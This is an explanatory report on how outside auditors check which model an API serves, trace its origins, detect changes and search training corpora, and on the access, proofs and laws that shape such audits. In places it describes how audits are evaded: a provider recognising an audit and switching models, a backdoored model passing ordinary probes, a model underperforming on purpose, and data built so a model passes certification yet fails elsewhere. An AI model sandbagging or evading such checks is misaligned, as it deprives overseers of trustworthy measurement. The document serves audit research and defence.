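An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a particular model, and many companies may offer endpoints for the same one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, check whether an endpoint serves the model it advertises by comparing its outputs with those of a trusted copy. Their main version of the test works as follows:

1. The auditor takes 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and collects about ten continuations of each from the trusted copy and ten from the endpoint.
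2. Software compares pairs of continuations of the same extract, position by position, and counts the matches.
3. The test statistic is the average number of matches between two continuations from the copy, plus the average between two from the endpoint, minus twice the average between one of each.
4. To see how large the statistic gets by chance, the auditor draws two new groups of continuations from the trusted copy, calculates the statistic for them, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these values that are at least as large as the real one.

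Suppose two continuations from the copy match in 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the endpoint match in 14, and one from each match in 9. Apart from scaling, the statistic is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both groups came from the same model with the same settings, the three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be close to zero.

In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 per cent against watermarking and several degrees of quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run). In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test always detected a swap between unrelated models. It detected swaps within the Llama family less reliably, and identified Llama 3.1 70B in place of the 8B version as a swap 75 per cent of the time.

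Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, using the weights published by Meta as the trusted copy. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that the team shared nothing with any of the providers before publication.)

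A flag shows that the outputs differ, but the weights may still be the same. For example, Perplexity's continuations of one extract were unusually similar to each other, which a different sampling setting could also cause. A flag also doesn't show that the system knows less. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on a programming test, the distance between the endpoints' outputs explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the gap between their scores. An auditor should therefore run the knowledge test on a flagged endpoint rather than rely on published results for the model.

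### Comparing what two endpoints recall

*KBF* compares facts instead of wording. It is aimed at resellers, which charge for access to a well-known model and could profit by secretly serving a cheaper one. Asking the system for its name doesn't reliably reveal the swap, because a reseller can write a system prompt instructing any model to call itself Claude.

The method uses numerical facts near the edge of the genuine model's knowledge, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Most models agree on common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one query to the next. For some facts between these extremes, the genuine model keeps giving the same number while other models often give a different one. The number doesn't have to be right, and a repeated mistake can be especially useful because another model may not make it.

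For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers kept 224 such questions. When they put these to the official API again, 1.3 per cent of the answers (about three) differed from the stored ones. To allow for chance, the test uses the upper 99 per cent confidence limit on that rate, about 4.4 per cent (ten questions), and flags a reseller whose mismatch rate is significantly higher. It flagged one reseller with a rate of 13.4 per cent (30 questions) and passed another with 5.4 per cent (about 12).

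Across 16 endpoints, the method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine endpoints, or in 28 more in September 2026. If those 44 checks were independent, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 7 per cent.

The method flagged 12 of 42 endpoints across the study's eleven platforms, including 7 of 28 on six reseller platforms. Ten of the twelve were advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Seven platforms sold these models at two prices, and the mismatch rate averaged about 16 per cent at the lower price and between 5 and 8 per cent at the higher one. Substituting cheaper models would produce this pattern, but the researchers treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not proof of fraud.

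The two methods are useful for different audits. *KBF* tested both on endpoints with added role instructions, retrieved documents or different sampling settings. Both caught all 60 substitutions, but model equality testing also flagged the genuine model in 29 of 30 trials, while *KBF* never did. Model equality testing reacts to any change in the outputs, including changes caused by a new instruction. An auditor who wants to know whether a system's factual recall matches the genuine model's will get fewer irrelevant alarms from *KBF*.

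However, *KBF* misses some changes. It flagged none of nine quantized endpoints. It also missed 13 of 85 substitutions in which a more expensive model replaced a cheaper one, since a stronger model can reproduce many of the weaker model's correct answers. Resellers have little reason to make that swap, but an auditor looking for hazardous knowledge would particularly want to detect it.

Partial diversion is also harder to detect. In simulations that reused stored answers, two rounds of questions gave a 95 per cent chance of detection only when the reseller diverted at least 15 to 55 per cent of requests, depending on which two models were involved. The auditor in the earlier example could easily miss a diversion of 10 per cent.

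### Tracing a model's origins

An auditor may also want to know whether an API serves a modified version of a known model. If a company had built its product on an OLMo model, for example, the auditor could search OLMo's public training data, although the company's own fine-tuning data would remain hidden.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* describes a method that needs only black-box access to check whether two models' outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models. The paper reports that, in tests on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs the method identified as related really were, and that it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the much larger models behind commercial APIs.

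Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, studied an auditor who can't choose the prompts and sees only ordinary traffic. They tested 182 variants from six model families. When the API returned one log-probability per token, their method separated descendants of a known model from other models in the same family with an AUC between 0.85 and 1.00. Without log-probabilities, the method could no longer separate them, though an auditor who knew the prompts could still compare the texts.

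Even with log-probabilities, the method could not identify which descendant the API was serving, and a system prompt written to defeat it did so. Kim and Lee recommend using it to choose which cases to investigate further, not to prove them. The names in a provider's catalogue cannot replace such tests. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) points out that a shared family name does not establish that one model's weights came from another's.

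### When only the developer has the genuine model

All of these methods need a reference that the auditor trusts. Gao and colleagues had Meta's weights, *KBF* relies on the official API, and Kim and Lee start from a known model. Nobody outside the developer can check the weights of the leading closed models, so an auditor can show that a reseller's endpoint behaves like the developer's API, but not that the API serves the model described in the developer's safety report.

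The auditor can still compare responses from the developer's API across days, accounts and cloud platforms. If two sets of responses differ, the model or its surroundings must differ too, but the comparison does not show which set comes from the system the developer described. If all the responses agree, they may all come from the right model or from the same wrong one.

A provider could also recognise an audit and switch models during it. *Trust from afar* studied this with variants of GPT-2, a small early model. One switching system passed a test of repeated tokens but failed once the test mixed several kinds of prompt. A model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, passed every ordinary set of prompts. Probes designed around the trigger exposed it with one query, but a real auditor wouldn't know the trigger.

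The study concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out such a switch. It proposes adding a cryptographic proof that ties each answer to a model the provider committed to in advance. This requires the provider's cooperation and a lot of computing. Chauvin and colleagues report that one existing system needs several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. In another proposal, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), a trusted auditor reads only what users can see but holds secret material for checking it. An outsider with only an API key has neither the proof nor the secret material. The outsider can at best make the test hard to recognise by wording the questions like ordinary requests and spreading them among real ones.

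### How long a finding lasts

Comparing an API's current outputs with its past ones needs no outside reference and has become very cheap. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the log-probabilities of the first token of the reply. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over 24 readings with averages over the next 24. This costs 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

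Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Almost all were on endpoints serving models with public weights, whose users might expect stability. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. It also needs log-probabilities, which only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned.

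A 2026 method detects changes to a model using only the text of its replies. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most probable token, so most prompts get the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied and the first token varies. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie. The auditor finds such prompts by trying many short inputs three times each, then repeats five of them three times a day. If nothing has changed and the ties are exact, all three replies to a given prompt will start with the same token on a quarter of days, but this will happen for all five prompts on only about one day in a thousand.

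With this method, Chauvin and colleagues detected lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days. One of these changes had a public explanation. On 29 January 2026, Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

These rates give a rough idea of how quickly an audit goes out of date. The 37 changes in the earlier study amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, an endpoint has an 81 per cent chance of going three months without a change and a 42 per cent chance of going a year. The later study found changes about three times as often, on a different and mostly cheap set of endpoints. The auditor should therefore measure the endpoint in question instead of relying on an average.

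Factual recall seems to survive many of the small changes that the more sensitive methods detect. When *KBF* repeated its factual questions, all 16 endpoints were still consistent with their original answers after seven weeks, and so were 10 of the 11 retested after 179 days. The exception was GLM-5, whose share of mismatches had risen from 4.2 to 16.5 per cent. A provider can also change a filter without changing the model, and a monitor that only sends the letter "x" would probably not detect this, so the auditor should also repeat a few of the audit's own questions.

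A positive finding lasts longer than a negative one. If the system gave the private address on 5 October, that remains true whatever the provider does next, and if the weights are public the model can go on giving it elsewhere. A finding that the system did not give the address applies only to the system as it was that day. For either finding to be of use to a later reader, the audit report has to record:

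- the provider, the endpoint and the exact model version, including any version name that the API returned
- the date and time of each query, and the account that sent it
- the full prompts and settings, including the temperature, the length limit, any reasoning setting and the number of tries
- which tools were on, which were off, and which the auditor could not control
- the complete replies, including refusals, errors and empty responses

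It is better to report the result as "On 5 October 2026, with web search switched off, this version gave the correct address in none of 300 replies to the attached prompts" than as "The model does not know the address."

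## What further access or disclosure would answer what queries cannot?

A finding of "none of 300 replies" describes what one system did on one day. The regulator may also want to know whether the model contains the address, and the novelist still wants to know whether the developer trained on her book. Researchers agree that more queries are unlikely to settle either question, but they disagree about how much further access or disclosure an auditor should get.

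### Are queries the minimum or too little?

Casper and colleagues argue that relying on queries alone misleads auditors. A finite number of queries can show that a fault exists, but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. A developer who knows what the test looks like can also correct the model's answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying fault.

Their example of what weights would add concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with an API can only compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users. An auditor with the activations can train a classifier to read from them which kind of user the model is talking to. If no classifier can do this, the model probably has no information on which to base a difference in its answers. (Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect, and a classifier may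 miss something that is there.)

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, review what a developer could show an auditor and find most of it less informative than it looks. The same training data can produce many different models, depending on the design and the details of training. So can the same training procedure, or the same architecture with different weights. Auditors need access to the finished model to see how it behaves, so Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access. This access exposes few secrets, is easy to repeat, and still works after the developer changes the architecture.

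Black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice only if the system treats the auditor like any other user. A provider can switch models during an audit, or a model can underperform on purpose, so the claim that a match is guaranteed is too strong.

The two papers are compatible on the role of queries. Casper and colleagues don't propose abandoning queries, and Cen and Alur say that queries are not always enough. Queries can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, for instance, and Cen and Alur suggest adding token probabilities or evidence from related open models where an audit needs them. The papers differ on how much access auditors should have by default. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny the audit is meant to provide. Cen and Alur think that access to the whole training process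 is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each one.

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being audited. Whether the system can give out the private address is a question about behaviour, so the auditor has to test the system. Seeing the corpus can't replace that test, since BLOOM failed most questions whose answers appeared in about ten of its training documents. Whether the novel was in the corpus is a question about what the developer did, so it makes sense to inspect the data, even though the same data can produce many models.

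Cen and Alur also offer a way to decide how much further access an audit needs. They treat the audit as a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis corresponds to a legal presumption, and the party seeking to overturn it bears the burden of proof. If the law presumes that the developer did not use the novel, the novelist needs evidence with a known false positive rate. Membership inference can't supply that, so she must get the model to recite long passages or have the corpus inspected. If the law instead presumed that developers had used any book that circulates widely online, the developer would have to show that this one was missing, which would give it a reason to let someone search the corpus.

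### Matching the access to the question

An auditor who asks for "full access" is likely to get a refusal, and for most questions does not need it.

| Open question | Least access that would help | What could stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model lack the knowledge? | Fine-tuning through an API | Whether some other kind of training would bring the knowledge out |
| Was this text in the corpus? | A search service over the corpus | Paraphrases, and whether the service covers the whole corpus |
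| Had the model seen the test? | Token probabilities for text that the auditor supplies | Shuffled or reworded copies, which call for a corpus search |
| Is this the model that the developer described? | Token probabilities to notice a change; a supervised comparison with the weights to identify the model | Whether the provider goes on serving the same model afterwards |
| Did the developer filter out a whole kind of material? | Supervised inspection of random samples, plus a search | Material too rare for the samples and too varied for the search |

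An auditor can fine-tune a model without having its weights, because the developer can run the training on its own servers with examples that the auditor sends, as OpenAI did when it let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning under white-box access, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes it as grey-box access for this reason, provided that it is unfiltered. The proviso matters for the hazardous procedure, because a service that rejects training examples about dangerous biology can't be used to find out how quickly the model relearns it. The auditor also has to train on some facts and test on others, or the model will only repeat what the auditor just taught it.

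Access to the weights would let an auditor use the probes that found hidden knowledge in small models, even when the right answer never came up in 1,000 attempts. An auditor who needs to know what a model might reveal under some future prompt has a good reason to ask for the weights, but they would add little to the question about the novel.

Sometimes a small disclosure is enough. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests that use a model's training record to check whether another model derives from it. For developers who won't publish the whole record, the paper proposes releasing part of it, such as the order in which the model saw its Wikipedia articles. This would help an outsider identify a reseller's model while revealing little about the rest of the corpus.

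### Searching a corpus that stays with the developer

A search service answers the novelist's question without giving her the training data. She submits her text, software on the developer's servers compares it with that data, and she gets back the number of matching documents and the length of each match.

*The ROOTS Search Tool* (2023) introduced a public search tool for BLOOM's training corpus. Its makers believed it was the first principled effort to give search access to the training corpus of an existing large language model. Researchers already choose some models because their training data is open. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) used OLMo 2 because its team wanted to know whether models had seen its unpublished documents, and knew of no reliable way to check models with closed data. The team compared every sentence in its collection with the whole released training set.

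Searching sentence by sentence misses text that has changed on the way into the corpus, for example through scanning errors or altered hyphens. Olsen, Lison and colleagues (2026), in *FindMyText*, present a search tool that tolerates such changes. It works as follows:

1. The software cuts a document into overlapping sequences of four words and turns each sequence into a number, called a hash.
2. It slides a window over the hashes, six at a time, and keeps only the smallest in each window. These are the document's fingerprints. Any nine consecutive words that two texts share are certain to give them at least one fingerprint in common (4 + 6 − 1 = 9).
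3. An index lists every document and position in which each fingerprint occurs.
4. For each fingerprint that the auditor's text shares with a document, the software subtracts its position in the text from its position in the document.
5. It links fingerprints that lie within 30 characters of each other in the text and whose differences from step 4 are within 10 of each other. The score is the size of the largest linked group, and groups of fewer than five don't count.

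The subtraction separates copying from coincidence. If a page of the novel starts at character 1,000 of the novelist's file and at character 51,000 of a web page, every fingerprint from the novel's page gives a difference of about 50,000. A stray six-character page number in the web page shifts the later differences to 50,006, which is close enough to keep them in the same chain. Common phrases that happen to occur in both texts give widely varying differences.

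Olsen and colleagues tested the tool on three collections. For each, they used 1,000 texts that shared about half a page with some document in the collection and 1,000 that shared no more than a sentence or two. They made the first group hard to detect by editing the shared passage and placing it within unrelated text, and the second hard to rule out by paraphrasing and reordering real documents. The tool's AUC was 0.998 for Wikipedia, 0.991 for scientific papers and 0.999 for general web pages. Counting shared fingerprints gave AUCs of 0.868, 0.335 and 0.907.

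The results are very good, but the researchers tuned the tool on examples generated the same way as the test examples, and text in real corpora may be damaged in other ways. The largest collection had 50.7 million documents, about a sixtieth of the number used to train the largest OLMo model. The test also counts a paraphrase as a non-match. That suits a copyright claim about copying, but an auditor looking for the hazardous procedure would also need to search by meaning.

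With a private search service, unlike a public one, the auditor can't see whether the index covers everything. The auditor can test it by searching for texts that the model recites at length. If the model produces three pages of a book and the search finds no trace of it, the index is incomplete or the search is faulty. Short recitations are less suitable. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers removed certain sequences from a model's training data and retrained it, and the new model could still complete some of them word for word.

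The developer may offer a cleaned sample of the corpus instead of a search. Removing names and addresses protects the people in the data, but it also removes what the auditor is looking for. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) measured a related problem in *Access Denied*, using simulated fairness audits of two decision systems, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. Stripping down or anonymising individual records could strongly increase the auditor's errors, even though the task was one of the simplest in the field.

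Counts are easier to protect. Under differential privacy, the developer adds a random amount to each count so that nobody can tell whether any one record is in the data. If the random amount is usually below 20, the auditor can still learn that about 30,000 documents contain a home address. But the auditor can't learn whether one particular address appears once or not at all, because the random amount is meant to hide that. To answer the question about the private person, someone the developer and the regulator both trust has to look at the unprotected data.

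Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that would let auditors run their own analyses as well as a fixed set of searches. The auditor writes and debugs a program on a mock version of the model and data, then submits it to run on the real ones. The developer can inspect the program before it runs and the results before releasing them.

### What cryptographic proofs can show

With a search service, the auditor has to trust that the developer searched the right data. Cryptographers are trying to remove the need for that trust with two tools. The first is a commitment, a short code that the developer computes from its data or weights and publishes. The code reveals nothing about the data or weights but prevents the developer from swapping them later. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the developer show the auditor that a statement about the committed data or weights is true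 without revealing anything else.

A complete proof of training would show that the committed weights resulted from running a stated training procedure on the committed data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which the provider first supplies such a proof, and auditors can later request computations on the committed data and weights, which remain secret. An auditor could request a search for the novel. Both a positive and a negative result would be reliable, since data outside the commitment could not have contributed to the weights.

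The obstacle is the time that proving takes. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems, and the largest model among them has 10.1 million parameters. Proving one training step of that model took 882 seconds. At that rate, proving all 143,000 steps of Pythia's training would take four years, and even the smallest Pythia model has seven times as many parameters.

Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving something else. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves what loss the model has on it. For 512 tokens, they estimate 41 to 59 seconds of proving for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor checks the proof in less than half a second. (The times are sums of separately measured parts of the computation, run on made-up numbers, so a complete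 proof may take longer.)

This gives the auditor trustworthy likelihoods without the weights. That would help the newspaper that hid a random string in its article, because the newspaper needs the model's loss on all 1,000 candidate strings and a text-only API doesn't provide it. At 50 seconds each, 1,000 separate proofs would take about 14 hours. But the method does not show which data the developer used. Liang and colleagues suggest that an auditor could treat a low loss on a text as a sign of membership. That test would have all the weaknesses of membership inference, even if the proof of the loss is sound.

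It matters whether a provider commits to a model before or after seeing the audit questions. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show that a provider that sees the questions first can construct training data so that a model honestly trained on it passes the audit and fails elsewhere. In one of their attacks, the model scored over 99 per cent on the audit data and under 30 per cent on new samples of the same kind. They examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly open to such attacks. The cryptography was sound in each case, and the weakness came from reusing known test data, as it does with public benchmarks.

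Proofs of training also usually rely on the assumption that the provider can't make up or alter the committed data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) makes this assumption and describes it as usual in the field. This gap could be serious for the novelist. A developer could use another model, trained on her book, to write summaries and imitations of it, and put those in the envelope. The proof would be correct, but a search of the envelope for her sentences would find nothing.

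*ZKPROV* (2025) proposes a more limited guarantee: proof that a model was trained or fine-tuned on a particular approved dataset, without revealing the dataset's contents. This might suit a hospital that must show it used only records with the right permissions. It is less suited to the novelist's complaint, which concerns data that nobody approved.

The most practical recent proposal, *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), gives up some certainty to save time. The developer runs software during training that records a fingerprint of the weights before and after each step, along with a code for the batch of data. Each record is chained to the one before, which makes later tampering visible. The software also replays a random selection of steps to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change in the weights. A verifier can then ask whether a given text was in the training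 data. With the software running, training a model of 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

How much the record proves depends on what share of the training steps the software replays. If it replays 1 per cent, a developer who gives false data for 300 steps escapes every replay about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300), but one who does so for only one step escapes 99 per cent of the time. A whole book can fit in one step, since a 90,000-word novel is roughly 120,000 tokens and a step of a large training run can take in millions. Replays alone are therefore much better at exposing a large undeclared dataset than a single undeclared book.

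The method has other limits. The fast version relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't tamper with it. The method also doesn't work on a model that has already finished training. If the developer publishes the weights, the record can show that a particular test was not in the training data. With only an API, the record certifies nothing about the data, so an auditor would have to inspect the model under supervision to make use of it.

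### Why developers refuse

Developers give several reasons for keeping auditors out, and some are easier to meet than others.

Security is the most obvious concern about giving auditors more access. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. An auditor's notes on which attacks got past a filter would also help an attacker.

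Further access or disclosure could also expose trade secrets. Cen and Alur think the training procedure is arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial model, and a detailed account of how a developer selects its data would help competitors copy the procedure. Auditors who work for several companies could also carry what they learn from one to the next, even unintentionally.

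Casper and colleagues answer these objections with examples from other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear sites in person. Financial auditors face penalties if they break confidentiality rules. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that never releases the weights. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than its auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them. Charnock and colleagues point out that company staff would still have to set up and supervise the auditors' access, often just before a release.

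Privacy constrains access to the training data in particular, because a web corpus contains personal details of people who never agreed to an audit. This is a stronger reason to stop auditors from copying the corpus than to stop them from searching it, and the private person in the regulator's example would presumably want someone to search it.

Legal exposure is different because no safeguard removes it. Olsen and colleagues write that commercial developers have been reluctant to disclose their training data, often for fear of lawsuits. A confidentiality agreement can stop an auditor from leaking the corpus. But if the search finds the novel, that result could lead to the lawsuit the developer fears, and withholding it from the novelist would defeat the purpose of her audit. Developers are therefore more likely to accept searches for hazardous biology, where they and the auditor want the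 same result, than searches for copyrighted books. Only a legal duty or a court order is likely to change that.

### Two sets of levels

Two papers from January 2026 try to replace the vague demand for "appropriate access" with defined levels. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL) for outside evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI assurance levels (AAL), which describe how confident an auditor can be in conclusions about a company's safety and security practices. What each level offers on training data varies a great deal:

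| Level | Access to the model | Information about the training data |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Topics and sources left out, sensitive topics left in, subjects covered by fine-tuning and safety training |
| AL2 | Grey-box | The same as AL1 |
| AL3 | White-box | A detailed breakdown of the datasets and an account of how the developer selected and filtered them |
| AAL-1 | Black-box, plus the model's scores for possible next tokens | Written statements about the training process |
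| AAL-2 | Grey-box | Parts of the training data |
| AAL-3 | White-box | The training data |
| AAL-4 | Inspection of the weights | Inspection of the training data, with logs that reveal tampering |

An auditor at AL1 or AL2 could not look up the novel, the address or a set of test questions. AL2 requires no more disclosure about data than AL1 because Charnock and colleagues meant AL2 to describe the state of the art, and they found no leading company that had told evaluators more. Their list of comprehensive disclosures includes "controlled querying of datasets", in effect a search service, but their summary of what AL3 provides omits it, so an auditor who wants it should ask for it by name.

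At AAL-2, the auditor sees some of the data, and how useful this is depends on the question. If the auditor gets a random 5 per cent of the documents and the novel is in only one document, the chance of finding it is 5 per cent. If there are 50 copies in separate documents, the chance is 92 per cent. Both figures depend on the selection being random, and Brundage and colleagues state that auditors at this level assume that what they see is representative and that the company is not deceiving them.

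AAL-2 is more useful for checking which model is answering, because it includes statistical signatures of the audited model, which the auditor compares with the deployed one. An outsider with only the developer's API has no such signatures to compare the deployed model with.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of 2026, given some investment. AAL-3, the first level that gives auditors access to all the training data, might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates are uncertain and depend on significant investment. They estimate that an audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million a year at higher levels. An AAL-1 audit examines one AI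 system in several ways, and audits from AAL-2 upwards also cover the company's practices more broadly. A narrower audit could include only the corpus search from AAL-3, and looking up one novel should cost far less than a full audit.

### What the rules give an auditor now

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer than any other rule to giving evaluators access to training data. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring signatories to give evaluation teams the training data, test sets and past results where this is appropriate to the risk and the evaluation method. The Code also treats 20 working days as suitable for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

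The word "appropriate" gives developers wide discretion, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about what it requires. The duty also concerns systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. An evaluator testing for the hazardous procedure could therefore use it to ask what the corpus contains on that subject, but it gives the novelist and the private person no right to a search.

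The public summaries of training data that the European Union and California require don't give access to the training data itself either. A reader can check a summary for gaps but can't look up a particular text in it.

Laws that provide for audits can also limit what the auditor sees. Cen and Alur quote California's privacy act, which states that its section on risk assessments does not require a business to reveal trade secrets. The EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors of large online platforms to keep what they learn confidential. New York City requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools, but the rules require statistics on how the tool has treated past applicants and do not require its maker to show the training data. An auditor relying on such a law may have a clear right to test the system but still need the developer's permission to see the training data.
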